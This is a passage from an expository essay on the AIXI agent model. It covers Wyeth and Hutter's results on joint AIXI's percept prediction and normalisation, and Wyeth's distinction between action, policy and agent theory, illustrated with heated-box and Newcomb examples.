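Suppose a robot thinks its hardware is equally likely to be healthy or damaged, and that healthy robots go to the charger 90% of the time and damaged robots 10% of the time. If joint AIXI considers going to the charger, it becomes 90% confident that it is healthy, while AIXI's confidence stays at 50%. Joint AIXI thus follows a form of evidential decision theory, so it could choose an action only because that action would be good news about itself, like the evidential agent that refuses to pet the kitten.

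Joint AIXI also has weaker guarantees than AIXI. It does not sample its actions from its own distribution, and its hypothesis class may not contain the process that produces them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the actions as if an adversary chose them, and ask whether joint AIXI still learns to predict the percepts.

The test environment only copies the agent's action, so the percept is 1 if the agent sends 1 and 0 if it sends 0. AIXI's mixture contains a short program for this environment. If that program is 10 bits long, the mixture gives the correct run of percepts a probability of at least about 1/1,000, up to a constant, however long the run is. The mixture therefore can't keep making large errors forever. For example, if a predictor gave the correct percept a probability of only 0.9 in each of 100 cycles, the probability of the whole run would fall below 0.00003.

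Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for joint AIXI, there is an infinite sequence of actions for which the probability of the correct run falls to zero. A person would notice the copying almost immediately, but joint AIXI's hypotheses must also account for the actions, and no program can produce this sequence.

Normalisation repairs this failure by dividing each possible symbol's probability by their total, so that the probabilities sum to one. If joint AIXI gives the correct percept a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.0001, normalisation raises the correct percept's probability to about 0.9998. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised distribution eventually predicts the percepts of every computable deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. The errors in the copying environment must therefore come from missing probability, not from a belief that the environment will stop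 copying. If joint AIXI interpreted missing probability as the chance of death, it would repeatedly expect a substantial chance of dying in a harmless world.

Neither theorem establishes how joint AIXI would behave in practice. The first depends on a specially chosen sequence of actions, which joint AIXI might never produce. The second shows that predictions become accurate for the actions the agent takes, but not that the agent takes good ones. It also doesn't establish how fast the agent learns. Wyeth and Hutter think the second theorem is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but this remains an open problem.

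Another proposed mixture may combine the advantages of both agents. It uses hypotheses about the whole sequence, but updates their weights only according to how well they predicted percepts given the actions taken. It assigns every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture assigns, so it cannot predict much worse than AIXI. Reflective AIXI instead avoids the problem by including agents like itself in its hypothesis class.

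### The best decision, policy or program

The anvil, the perilous environment and Orseau and Ring's contest pose different problems. Wyeth separates three questions in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*. Action theory concerns which decision is best, ignoring how the agent reaches it. Policy theory concerns which policy is best when the environment may be able to read it. Agent theory concerns which program or machine is best to build. *Coherent care* lists three aims of decision theory that correspond roughly to these questions.

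Wyeth thinks AIXI is arguably a general solution to action theory. He puts causal decision theory under action theory, functional decision theory and some forms of evidential decision theory under policy theory, and bounded optimality under agent theory. He knows of no general solution to policy theory or agent theory.

Another of Soares's versions of the HeatingUp game shows how the answers can differ. A box contains ten prizes. An agent can take one, or do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. If the box detects too much heat from the agent, it destroys the prizes. Suppose there are two other boxes, one without a heat detector and one that reads the agent's policy and destroys the prizes if the agent would crack the box.

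| Question | Type of box | Best answer | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decision? | No detector | Crack the box | 10 |
| Which policy? | Reads the policy | Take one prize | 1 |
| Which program? | Detects heat | Take one prize without calculating | 1 |

The last answer assumes that the designer doesn't know how to crack the box. A designer who knew how could store the solution in the program, which would then take all ten prizes without overheating.

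Wyeth concludes that the debate over whether causal or evidential decision theory is better looks "silly on many levels", because the two theories often answer different questions. He adds that the best thing to build might not be intelligent at all. If a flood is coming, for example, it might be a boat. A boat would outscore AIXI*tl* in a flood without making better decisions.

This example supports Wyeth's warning. But the same essay proposes that agent theory should decide which of the two decision theories is better, if people can choose their policies. That would judge an answer to one question by the standard of another, which can be reasonable. A designer who has to install a decision rule in a robot needs to know what each rule would earn. If the robot will often meet Newcomb's predictor, a rule that one-boxes is the better one to install. Wyeth agrees that an agent designed for a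 world full of such predictors should one-box, although he would two-box himself if he knew that he was not in a simulation.

Sjölander's measure and the designer's result show only which rule to install, so it is a mistake to infer from either which decision is right once the boxes are in place.

In Hutter's setting, choosing the best action at each step, the best policy or the best program leads to the same behavior. Only actions affect the environment, so a policy that always takes the best action is also the best policy. Computation carries no penalty, so the best program, if one exists, follows that policy. The three choices can lead to different behavior when the environment can respond directly to the policy, or when running the program has effects besides the actions it outputs.

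Whether an embedded game is a fair test of AIXI or AIXI*tl* depends on the claim being tested. The Precommitment game refutes the claim that AIXI*tl* is the best program of its size to run on a robot, but not the claim that AIXI chooses the best action given its beliefs and a fixed set of actions.
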